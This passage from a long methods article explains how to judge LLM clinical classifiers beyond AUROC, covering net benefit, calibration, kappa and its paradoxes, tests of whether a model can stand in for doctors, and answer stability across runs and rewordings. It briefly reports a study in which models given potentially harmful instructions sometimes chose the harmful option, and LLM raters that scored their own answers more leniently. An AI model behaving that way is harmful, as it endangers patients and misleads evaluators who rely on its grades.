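| GPT-5.3, plain prompt | 0.874 | 0.97 | 0.56 | −0.16 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.3, examples | 0.861 | 0.99 | 0.38 | −0.30 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.3, reasoning | 0.868 | 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.3, examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.74 |

The AUROC hardly changed between prompts, but specificity ranged from 0.38 to 0.67, which corresponds to about 216 and 115 false alarms among the 349 survivors. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would not notice such a difference.

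At a threshold of 0.5, the odds are 1, so net benefit is true positives minus false positives, divided by the number of patients. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.3 flagged 83 of the patients who died and about 154 who survived, for a net benefit of (83 − 154) / 435 = −0.16. XGBoost flagged 50 who died and 17 who survived, for a net benefit of +0.08. Treating everyone would score −0.60 and treating no one would score 0, so the LLM was better than treating everyone but worse than treating no one. This example uses 0.5 only because the study reports every model at that threshold, not as a clinical recommendation.

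GPT-5.3's output could still be useful despite the negative values. Suppose the intervention were closer monitoring, and the hospital would accept nine false alarms per death. Monitoring the same 237 patients would give a net benefit of 83/435 − (154/435)/9 = 0.15, compared with 0.11 for monitoring everyone. XGBoost with a cut-off of 0.16 would also reach about 0.15, though a cut-off chosen for this purpose might do better. GPT-5.3 ranked patients reasonably well, but a hospital would need local outcomes to find out which of the model's numbers corresponds to a real risk of 10%.

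The figures reported by Kuo and colleagues show that the LLM's predicted risks were too high, although the researchers did no calibration analysis and warn against reading their results as direct evidence of miscalibration. With the plain prompt, about 237 patients had a predicted risk of at least 50%, so at least 118 of them would be expected to die, but only 86 of all 435 patients did. Of the roughly 149 patients with a predicted risk of 86% or more, 44% died.

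The balanced thresholds follow a similar pattern, at 0.74 to 0.88 for the LLM and 0.16 for XGBoost. Kuo and colleagues say that they chose them using the Youden index, but for three of the four prompts the index is higher at a threshold of 0.5. For the prompt with examples and reasoning, for instance, the index is 0.57 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.50 at the chosen threshold of 0.74. The thresholds instead seem to be the points where sensitivity and specificity are about equal. Neither criterion accounts for how much harm a missed death or a false alarm would do.

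Kuo and colleagues also compared the two models' rankings of the 18 input items by importance. For XGBoost, they used SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which divides each prediction among the items according to how much each one moved it. For GPT-5.3, they asked the model to rank the items. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 depending on the prompt. Only the highest correlation was statistically significant, and only marginally (P = 0.049).

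SHAP ranked blood-pressure drugs, eye opening and pupil reactions highest. The SHAP and LLM rankings differed most on the motor score, which grades how a patient moves in response to commands or pain. The LLM ranked it high and SHAP ranked it near the bottom. The LLM's ranking may still be medically sound, because the motor score overlaps with eye opening, speech and limb strength, and XGBoost may have got the same information from those. The LLM's list is also a general opinion about the items, collected once per prompt, and does not measure what influenced its predictions.

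The comparison has several limitations. The example patients had all died, which may explain why the prompt with examples alone produced the most false alarms. Kuo and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, which did not show the exact model version, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. They submitted all 435 patients in one batch, so the answer for one patient may have depended on the others. They ran each prompt only once, so some of the differences between prompts could be differences between runs. XGBoost had the advantage of being trained on data from the same hospitals, although a hospital choosing between the two could often train it on its own data too.

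### The best AUROC and no net benefit

Conventional models can also fail at a threshold. In *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models*, Erdoğan, Yeşil and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models, but no LLMs, for predicting death, a serious heart problem or a stroke within 30 days of non-cardiac surgery. They trained the models at one Turkish hospital, where 3.8% of 707 patients had such an event, and tested them at another, where 10.1% of 378 did.

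Naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each patient characteristic as independent evidence, had the highest AUROC, 0.738. Its highest predicted risk was 7.2%, so at a 10% threshold it flagged nobody and its net benefit was zero. A form of gradient boosting had the highest net benefit at that threshold, 0.027, although its AUROC was lower, at 0.694.

At a 5% threshold, the order reverses. Naive Bayes had a net benefit of 0.068, compared with 0.053 for treating everyone. None of the other nine models exceeded 0.050, so the second hospital would have done better to treat everyone than to use any of them. These rankings are uncertain because there were only 38 events. The zero net benefit at 10% is also due to poor calibration, which local recalibration could probably correct.

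Recalibration can help LLMs in the same way. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) tested three LLM-based models that predict eight diseases. Their raw probabilities had worse Brier scores than predicting each disease's prevalence. After recalibration, all three had a higher net benefit than sending every patient for review, at thresholds below, near and above the average prevalence. Reviewing everyone is hard to beat at low thresholds but easy to beat above the prevalence, where it has a lower net benefit than reviewing no one.

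*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, found that decision curves are still uncommon in that field. Where researchers had calculated them, as in a large comparison on a national database, machine learning showed a modest gain over the established risk score.

### Objections to net benefit

Experts can choose different thresholds based on the same evidence. In 2013, American cardiology guidelines lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment, and a later US Preventive Services Task Force guideline raised it. Wynants and colleagues add that doctors' judgements of harm tend to differ from patients'.

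Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can act on a predicted risk without some threshold, so leaving it unstated does not avoid the choice. A decision curve lets readers apply their own threshold. This works well when one strategy is best across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, as with ADNEX. When the curves cross inside that range, as in the surgical study, someone still has to decide whose threshold to use. Averaging over all thresholds does not solve this problem. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explains that the Brier score amounts to such an average, which includes thresholds that no clinician would use.

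A hospital could describe the harms in the prompt and let the LLM decide. For this, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) requires the model's threshold to move in the right direction and by the right amount when the harms change. If a missed case goes from being nine times as bad as a false alarm to 19 times as bad, the threshold should fall from 10% to 5%. A model that flags more patients merely because the prompt sounds alarming does not meet this requirement. A system is easier to check if the LLM supplies only a probability and separate software applies the threshold.

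The usual net benefit formula assumes that the hospital has enough beds and staff to act on every flag. Suppose a team can visit only 50 of the 170 flagged patients in the invented cohort. Because the classifier gives only yes or no, the team has to pick at random and reaches about 24 patients who would die and 26 who would not. At a 10% threshold, net benefit falls from 0.07 to 0.02. Singh, Shah and Vickers provide formulas for net benefit under such limits in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*. Scarcity can also change the threshold. Where waiting lists are long, an unnecessary referral delays someone who needs the place, so false positives do more harm and the threshold should be higher.

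Published decision curves seldom include confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues defend this with the example of someone hurrying home who can take either of two buses. If past journeys averaged 30 minutes on one route and 35 on the other, the first is the better choice even if the difference is not statistically significant. This argument holds when both options cost the same to adopt. But a hospital that would have to buy, install and monitor an LLM can also wait and collect more data, and the size of the uncertainty matters to that decision. Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can help decide whether more research is needed.

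Using one threshold for everyone assumes that all patients face the same harms. A parent of young children may want a biopsy at a 3% risk of aggressive prostate cancer, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may prefer to wait until the risk reaches 15%. When there is time to talk, a calibrated probability lets each patient apply a personal threshold. In an emergency there is often no time for this, and a fixed rule is more practical.

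The harm of a false alarm also depends on what staff do with the flag. If it leads to closer monitoring, the harm is mostly extra work, but if it leads doctors to withdraw life support, a patient who would have survived may die. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 study of deaths in neurological intensive care, found a potential net benefit from using its model over treating everyone or no one. But nearly 70% of the patients whom the model classified as high risk at other hospitals survived, and the study warns that its decision curves do not count the specific harm of wrongly predicting a death.

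## Agreement with clinicians and the kappa statistic

Calibration and net benefit can only be measured on patients whose outcomes are known. Many studies of LLM classifiers have no outcome data, so they use a clinician's judgement as the reference label and report how often the model gave the same answer. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement expected by chance.

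### Calculating kappa

Suppose a doctor and a model each decide which of 1,000 patients need urgent review. Each flags 50, and 25 patients are on both lists.

| | Doctor flags | Doctor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Model does not flag | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 950 patients, or 95%. But two raters who each flagged 5% of patients at random would also agree most of the time. Both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of patients and both would pass over 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, for a total of 90.5%. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 as the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters fill:

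kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

Now suppose each flags 500 patients and 475 are on both lists. They again agree on 95%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.

The gap between kappas of 0.47 and 0.90 reflects a real difference. In the first case the model missed half of the patients the doctor flagged, and in the second it missed 5%. The 95% agreement in the first case comes mostly from patients nobody would have flagged.

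### The effects of prevalence and bias

With two classes, kappa can be rewritten to show what it depends on:

kappa = 1 − 2 × (share of disagreements) / (1 − P² + B²)

P is the share of patients both raters flag minus the share neither flags. B is the difference between the shares each rater flags. In the first example, P is 0.025 − 0.925 = −0.9 and B is 0, so kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.19 = 0.47.

When a flag is rarer, P² is larger and each disagreement lowers kappa more, which is called the prevalence effect. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, found an extreme case when LLMs labelled whether a chatbot's answers to mental health questions recommended tests or a specialist. Two of the LLMs agreed on 97.58% of the answers, but their kappa was 0.000 because nearly all the labels were "no" and the two did not agree on which answers deserved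 a "yes". Another pair agreed on 96.24% and had a kappa of 0.375.

The bias effect raises kappa when the raters flag different numbers of patients. Suppose a doctor and a model agree on 600 of 1,000 patients: they both flag 300 and both leave 300 unflagged. If each rater alone flags 200 of the remaining 400, each flags 500 in total and kappa is 0.20. If the model alone flags all 400, it flags 700 in total, the doctor flags 300, and kappa rises to 0.31. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described both effects as paradoxes of kappa in 1990.

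### Other ways to correct for chance

Several alternatives to kappa use the same counts but define chance agreement differently.

| | Flag rare | Flag common | Disagreements evenly split | Disagreements one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
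| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes that chance agreement is always 50%, as if both raters tossed a coin for every patient. For two classes, it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it adds no information to the raw agreement.

Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess only on hard cases, and that hard cases are few when nearly all labels are the same. It sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of patients flagged. When the flag is rare (q = 5%), chance agreement is 9.5%, compared with 90.5% under Cohen's formula. AC1 is therefore slightly higher for the model that missed half of the patients the doctor flagged than for the one that missed 5%.

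Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It calculates expected disagreement from all the raters' labels pooled together, which treats the raters as interchangeable. Pooling removes the bias effect but leaves the prevalence effect. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing labels.

A hospital that wants to find rare emergencies should be wary of PABAK and AC1, because both can be high even when the raters agree only on which patients are well. It is safest to publish the full table of counts, which also lets readers calculate agreement separately for each class. In the first example, agreement is 50% on flagged patients, because the 25 patients flagged by both raters account for 50 of the 100 flags, and 97% on unflagged patients.

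### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Studies often describe kappa values in words. On the most common scale, by Landis and Koch, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. On Fleiss's scale, values above 0.75 are excellent, 0.40 to 0.75 is fair to good and anything lower is poor. *Inter- and Intraobserver Variability in Bowel Preparation Scoring for Colon Capsule Endoscopy* cites both scales and describes Fleiss's guidelines as "equally arbitrary".

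Neither scale adjusts for how common the flag is or how serious an error would be. The two examples with 95% agreement would be rated "moderate" and "almost perfect". Small samples also make kappa imprecise. In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, emergency physicians reviewed the urgency levels that nurses had given 50 patients. Kappa was 0.793, reported as substantial, but its confidence interval ran from 0.601 to 0.985.

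### Weighted kappa for urgency levels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so placing a patient one urgency level too low counts the same as placing the patient four levels too low. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Linear weights penalize a disagreement by the number of levels between the two answers, and quadratic weights penalize it by the square of that number. Suppose a doctor and two models each sort the same 300 patients into three levels, with 100 patients on each level, and each model disagrees with the doctor on 80 patients.

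| | Kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: all 80 one level off | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Model B: all 80 two levels off | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With quadratic weights, model A's average penalty is 80/300 = 0.27. By chance, 4/9 of patients would be one level off and 2/9 two levels off, giving an average penalty of 4/9 + 4 × 2/9 = 1.33, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.27/1.33 = 0.80. Researchers should state which weights they used, since the choice alone changes model A's kappa from 0.70 to 0.80. Nedos and colleagues used quadratic weights for their Greek emergency patients. Some of the seven LLMs agreed moderately with the physicians, but none agreed well enough to triage on its own.

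Kappa penalizes overestimating and underestimating urgency equally, although making a patient in danger wait is much worse than seeing a mild case early. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots' urgency ratings with reference levels on 150 respiratory scenarios, 50 of them high-risk.

| | Weighted kappa | High-risk cases given too low an urgency |
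|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 0.92 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.89 | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.84 | 11 of 50 (22%) |

All three models reached "almost perfect" agreement with the reference on Landis and Koch's scale, but Grok 4.1 underestimated the urgency of more than a fifth of the high-risk cases, five of them severely.

### When the clinicians are wrong

Kappa stays the same when the two raters swap places, so it cannot show which of them is right. In the study of 50 triaged patients, nurses and physicians disagreed on four, and each time the nurse had chosen the lower urgency. Kappa was 0.793, and it would have been the same if the nurses and physicians had swapped ratings for those four patients. A model scored against the nurses' labels would be marked wrong on those patients if it agreed with the physicians.

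The problem is worst when clinicians make the same mistake. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are having a heart attack, 40 of them without chest pain. Two doctors both flag the 60 with chest pain and miss the other 40. Three models assess the same patients:

| | Heart attacks found | False alarms | Kappa with either doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the doctors | 60 of 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Finds every heart attack | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0.73 |
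| Copies the doctors, adds 40 healthy patients | 60 of 100 | 40 | 0.73 |

The model that repeats the doctors' mistake gets the highest possible kappa. The perfect model gets a lower kappa, no higher than that of the model that adds 40 false alarms. An LLM could plausibly learn such a mistake, because it learns partly from text that clinicians wrote.

Patient outcomes can distinguish between these models, and can also change how a model compares with clinicians. The plainly prompted LLM that Wong and Wong tested in Hong Kong matched the senior nurses' consensus in only 54% of cases. If both had used the five levels evenly, chance agreement would be 20% and kappa about 0.4. Kappa can also be calculated from their counts against what later happened to the patients, with the three most urgent levels counted as a prediction of a serious outcome. This kappa is 0.65 for the LLM and 0.72 for the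 nurses on duty, so the LLM performed much closer to those nurses than its poor match with the senior nurses would suggest. Even this comparison doesn't account for how harmful different errors are, and the LLM made more errors than the nurses on duty but missed fewer serious cases.

A clinician's judgement is still the best available label for some questions, such as whether a note describes a patient as confused. But a model's measured agreement then depends on whose judgement counts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of LLMs that grade other systems' medical output, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a model that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

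### Comparing a model with doctors who disagree

Doctors often disagree, so it seems unreasonable to expect a model to agree with them perfectly. Researchers therefore compare the kappa between the model and doctors with the kappa between doctors.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs fill in the gaps in medical exam questions. Physicians and nine LLM raters then marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten physicians marked the answers to the same 200 questions. The average kappa across the 45 pairs of physicians was 0.612.

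These marks also show the prevalence effect. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was rarely right, with a kappa of 0.618. They agreed on only 82.9% of the answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but with a higher kappa of 0.656.

The best LLM rater, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict, and the weakest had 0.327. The physicians' kappa with one another was 0.612, but this is not directly comparable, because a majority vote cancels out individual slips and is easier to agree with than a single colleague. Philipp and colleagues so compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709, slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash's.

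The confidence intervals were 0.619 to 0.754 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.668 to 0.746 for the physicians. Philipp and colleagues point out that overlapping intervals do not establish equivalence. They also found two problems that kappa does not reveal. Four of the five LLMs that marked their own answers scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than LLMs from other families did. The physicians also abstained more often as questions got harder, from a median of 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never abstained. Kappa leaves out abstentions, so raters get no credit for admitting they don't know.

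*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs with seven resident physicians on 360 acted consultations. Each model and physician proposed up to three diagnoses per case. The kappas between DeepSeek-V3 and the physicians completely overlapped those among the physicians. Kopanichuk and colleagues conclude that kappa is too coarse to rank models here. It uses only the first diagnosis on each list, and it counts two closely related diagnoses as complete disagreement.

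They propose a ratio instead. For each pair of raters, they calculate recall, the share of cases in which the raters' lists of diagnoses have at least one in common, and precision, the share of all possible pairings between the lists that match. The stricter version of the ratio divides the model's average score with the physicians by the physicians' average score with each other. For example, if the model shares a diagnosis with a physician in 58% of cases and two physicians do so in 50%, the ratio is 1.16. For recall with three diagnoses, the ratio was 1.16 for DeepSeek-V3, 1.13 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Llama-405B.

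The ratio is easier to interpret than kappa and gives credit for a second or third guess, but it doesn't correct for chance and still measures only agreement. A value above 1 means that the model is closer to the typical physician than physicians are to each other. A model that copied the physicians' shared mistakes would also score above 1. The study could have checked who was right in at least half of the consultations, because the person acting the patient had been told the disease, but its scores compare the models only with the physicians. The more lenient version of the ratio divides the model's best result with any physician by the worst result between two physicians, and all eight models passed it on precision. The result also depends on software that decides whether two diagnoses match. In one published example, pelvic inflammatory disease and interstitial cystitis, a bladder condition,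 are counted as a match.

Li and colleagues' review of 134 studies compares the kappas between LLM graders and human experts in ten of them. The median was 0.78 and the range 0.59 to 0.88, although the review's discussion gives the upper end as 0.93. The median is hard to interpret because the ten studies covered tasks as different as checking image quality and grading discharge summaries, with different shares of positive labels. In the study with the lowest kappa, raw agreement was still 80%. High kappas can also fall when the inputs change. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after researchers altered them. Most of this evidence concerns grading text rather than diagnosing patients.

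### Can a model that agrees as well as a doctor replace one?

Such results invite the argument that a model which agrees with doctors as well as they agree with each other can stand in for one of them. Spelled out, it needs these premises:

1. The doctors' agreement with each other is good enough to serve as a standard.
2. The study measured the model's agreement and the doctors' agreement in the same way, on the same cases.
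3. The model's agreement is no lower than the doctors', by more than a margin fixed in advance.
4. The model's disagreements do no more harm than the doctors' disagreements.
5. Where the model and the doctors agree, they are usually right.
6. Giving the label is the only part of the doctor's work that the model would take over.

Doctors can agree too little for their judgments to serve as a standard. In Philipp and colleagues' study, physicians' ratings of how difficult the questions were had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.208, so a model could match them without being much use. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o agreed with physicians more than nurses did on about 1,500 children, with a kappa of 0.69 compared with 0.42. But the physicians' answers were the reference, so a nurse who correctly disagreed with a physician was counted as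 wrong.

A fair comparison also needs doctors who gave their labels without seeing the model's answer, since the answer may sway them.

The absence of a significant difference between two kappas does not prove that they are equal, although many studies treat it as proof. *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion*, for example, tested an image model (not an LLM) that looks for rectal cancer growing into nearby veins. The model's agreement with senior radiologists did not differ significantly from the agreement between senior and mid-level radiologists (p = 0.074). Studies with fewer patients are less likely to detect a real difference.

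Interchangeability tests require evidence that a new method doesn't reduce agreement by more than a set limit, rather than treating two methods as equivalent unless a difference is found. Radiologists use them to compare scanning methods, as in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*. Researchers measure how often two readers agree when both use the standard method and how often they agree when one uses the new method, then calculate a confidence interval for the difference. If agreement falls from 84% to 81% and the interval for the loss runs from 1 to 5 percentage points, a team that had agreed beforehand to accept a loss of up to 6 points could adopt the new method, but a team with a limit of 4 points could not. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* applies the same idea to software that measures how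 well the heart pumps.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed such a test for LLMs. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 cases:

1. Leave out one rater and count the cases in which the LLM matches the remaining raters at least as well as the left-out rater does.
2. Count the cases in which the left-out rater matches them at least as well as the LLM does. Ties count for both.
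3. Test whether the LLM's share is significantly above the rater's share minus a margin, which is 20 percentage points when the raters are experts.
4. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

One of their datasets contains ratings of skin lesions by six trained raters. Four LLMs had similar correlations with the raters (0.67 to 0.73), but Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded against all six raters and GPT-4o against none. The LLMs passed on colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders, which are warning signs of melanoma. An LLM could therefore pass on the overall score and still rate these warning signs poorly.

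*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to datasets in which different people rated different cases. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per case, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. For example, if the human raters have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, alpha with the LLM included must be reliably above 0.56. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. None of the 20 datasets was clinical.

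These tests are the best answer to the objection that doctors may be wrong. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes leaves patients no worse off than they are now, and for many questions there is no better label than the doctors' own. There is also some evidence that passing is associated with accuracy. One of Omar and colleagues' datasets consists of everyday photographs with known correct labels. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

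The reply works when a model replaces one rater on a panel, as Omar and colleagues simulate, but it is weaker if a hospital replaces all its doctors' judgements with those of one model. A second doctor sometimes catches the first one's error because the two make different mistakes, whereas a second run of the same model would often repeat the first run's error. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with all the raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the best possible score in their test by always giving the raters' majority answer, even when that answer is wrong.

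The margins also need rethinking for patient care. Calderon and colleagues allow an LLM to be somewhat worse than a human because it is cheaper, which makes sense for labelling research data. In triage, a 20-point margin could allow many missed emergencies. Both their test and the one from Omar and colleagues also average over all cases, so a model can pass by doing well on common, mild ones. A hospital could run the test separately on life-threatening cases, but Omar and colleagues found that a reliable result often takes about 100 cases, which a small emergency department might need months to collect.

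## Whether the same patient gets the same answer

Kappa measures agreement between a model and a doctor. Researchers can also check whether a model gives the same answer when asked about the same patient twice. An output is stable if it stays the same when nothing clinically relevant has changed.

A stable model can still be inaccurate. One that calls every patient low-risk always gives the same answer, but it is wrong about every patient who dies. A model can also have the same accuracy in two runs but make its errors on different patients, so steady average accuracy doesn't mean that each patient gets the same answer.

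Four kinds of test are in use, and they differ in what a good model should do:

| What the tester changes | What the answer should do |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt again) | Stay the same |
| The wording, but no clinical content | Stay the same |
| A clinical fact that matters | Change in the right direction |
| A demographic detail that does not matter | Stay the same |

A model that always recommended the same drug would pass every test except the third, which it would fail when a new result ruled the drug out. Evidence that rewording does not change a model's answers is therefore reassuring only if there is also evidence that the model responds to facts.

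### Steady AUROC, different patients

In the invented cohort of 1,000 patients used earlier, 100 die and 170 have a flag. In this example, the hospital flags patients at a risk of 10% or more and runs the model twice. In the second run, the predicted risk falls from 12% to 8% for 40 patients and rises from 8% to 12% for 40 others. Five patients in each group die. Everyone else's risk stays the same.

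| | Flagged in run 2 | Not flagged in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in run 1 | 130 (75 died) | 40 (5 died) |
| Not flagged in run 1 | 40 (5 died) | 790 (15 died) |

AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and calibration are identical in both runs, because each predicted risk was given to the same number of patients who died and the same number who survived. Yet 80 patients (8%) changed class, and 40 of the 170 patients flagged in the first run (24%) lost their flag. Kappa between the runs is 0.72. The average patient's risk moved by only 0.3 percentage points, but a movement that small changes a patient's class only near the threshold.

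A stability report should therefore give the share of patients who cross the threshold, the spread of each patient's probability and the kappa between runs. For more than two runs, it could follow *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026), a study of software bug reports. That study gives the share of cases with the same label in every run, Fleiss' kappa (a version for several raters) with the runs as raters, and the range of the accuracy scores.

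The report should also state the number of runs, because more runs give each patient's answer more chances to change. If a model flags a patient in 10% of runs, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but ten runs contain at least one disagreement 65% of the time. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.7% for disagreement between two runs and 22% for at least one disagreement across all runs, using the same data.

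Standard scores can hide changes in a model's answers for the same patient. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran two small open models repeatedly on 50 clinical tasks, for 1,000 runs in total. The benchmark result could stay the same across runs even when the model filed a materially different medical order.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

Most variation comes from sampling. A chatbot picks each token partly at random, and one different token early in the answer can lead to a different conclusion. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, but its answers often still vary. This is because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition. That order depends on the hardware and on which other users' requests the server processes in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding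 can change which one the model picks.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured both effects by having LLMs work through 16 invented patients from triage to follow-up, ten times each, and scoring six yes-or-no decisions per patient. For their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, pairs of runs differed on 2.2% of decisions about intensive care and 17.9% of decisions about whether to urge caution with a controlled drug. The prompt gave no criteria for urging caution, so the vague question may explain part of that difference. Of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, 75 came out the same way all ten times, so all the variation came from the other 21.

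Across six models, the overall share of comparisons in which a model gave the same patient different answers ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range, so a hospital can't infer a model's consistency from its size. At temperature 0, three of the four models run on the researchers' own computer gave the same answer every time. A model run on an outside company's servers still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons, down from about 10%.

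Some users can't set the temperature. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of removing identifying details from clinical notes, found that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the setting on Amazon's cloud service.

A hospital can also run the model five times and take the majority answer, which removed 39% of the disagreement for Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model. Voting needs only a few runs to give a stable answer for a patient the model flags 10% of the time, but it hardly helps when the model flags the patient half the time.

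*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a Mount Sinai test in which 20 open models received potentially harmful instructions. In 80.4% of groups of ten runs, the model gave the same category of response every time, but some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices. Consistency also depends on the system's design. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a triage system built on written guidelines that chose the correct urgency band in all ten runs for 47 of 50 scenarios. An LLM with web search changed its answer at least once in 13 of the 50.

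A supplier can also change the model without telling its users. Bellibatlu and colleagues made 400 calls to the outside server at temperature 0 and received 48 different system fingerprints, which identify the set-up that produced an answer. Suppliers also withdraw models, sometimes in the middle of a study. A hospital can detect unannounced changes by regularly rerunning the model on a fixed set of test patients. It first needs to know how much the answers normally vary between reruns, or it will mistake noise for a new version.

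### Rewording the case

Rewording a case to test a model can add or remove clinical information. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) therefore used physicians as a control and kept only the rewritten cases for which their majority recommendation stayed the same. The physicians' accuracy on these cases changed by 0.8 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell by 12.5 points in deciding whether a patient should see a clinician and by 19.5 in deciding on a test or referral. Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16.3 and 15.6. These are large drops, though both models are mid-sized open models that newer ones have overtaken.

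More recent models look steadier. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) paraphrased the ethically important sentences in medical dilemmas. Even when the paraphrase replaced every word, three frontier models changed fewer than 9% of their decisions on average, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same. Their decisions did change when the rewrite altered the values at stake. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional language swayed eight models that had to apply a stated rule. In its three medical scenarios, the average decision shifted by 0.0, 0.1 and −3.1 percentage points, and chance could explain all three. Those figures are averages, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The studies also used different tasks, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from newer models rather than easier questions.

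A model's answer can depend on who appears to be asking. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* presented 80 cases as questions from a patient, a general physician and an orthopaedic specialist. The patient version produced the most safety-critical errors, mainly because the model underestimated urgency. In the brain-haemorrhage study, the number of false alarms also varied across the four prompts, but the AUROC hardly changed.

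Language changes the kind of error as well as the number. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, English answers tended to recommend services that did not fit the local setting, while Traditional Chinese answers recommended unverified additional therapies. The order of information also affects the answer. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models given a triage case piece by piece stuck to the patient's first complaint and made poor use of later information.

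Using an LLM to grade the answers adds another source of variation. Liu and colleagues used two LLM graders on the same chatbot answers and got opposite results. Questions written with little detail got more advice to see a clinician than detailed questions did under one grader, and less under the other. Both differences were statistically significant.

### Probes under a change of style

A linear probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that uses the numbers an LLM computes internally while processing a text, rather than the LLM's written answer, to estimate whether a statement is correct. A hospital might use one to flag wrong answers, but only if it still works on text that differs from its training data.

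Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested in September 2026 whether linear probes still work when the same question is worded differently. They used four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and 500 US medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the questions as textbook prose, patient language, clinical shorthand and casual internet style. The probes were trained on the textbook version, where they told right answers from wrong with an average AUROC of 0.775.

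| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
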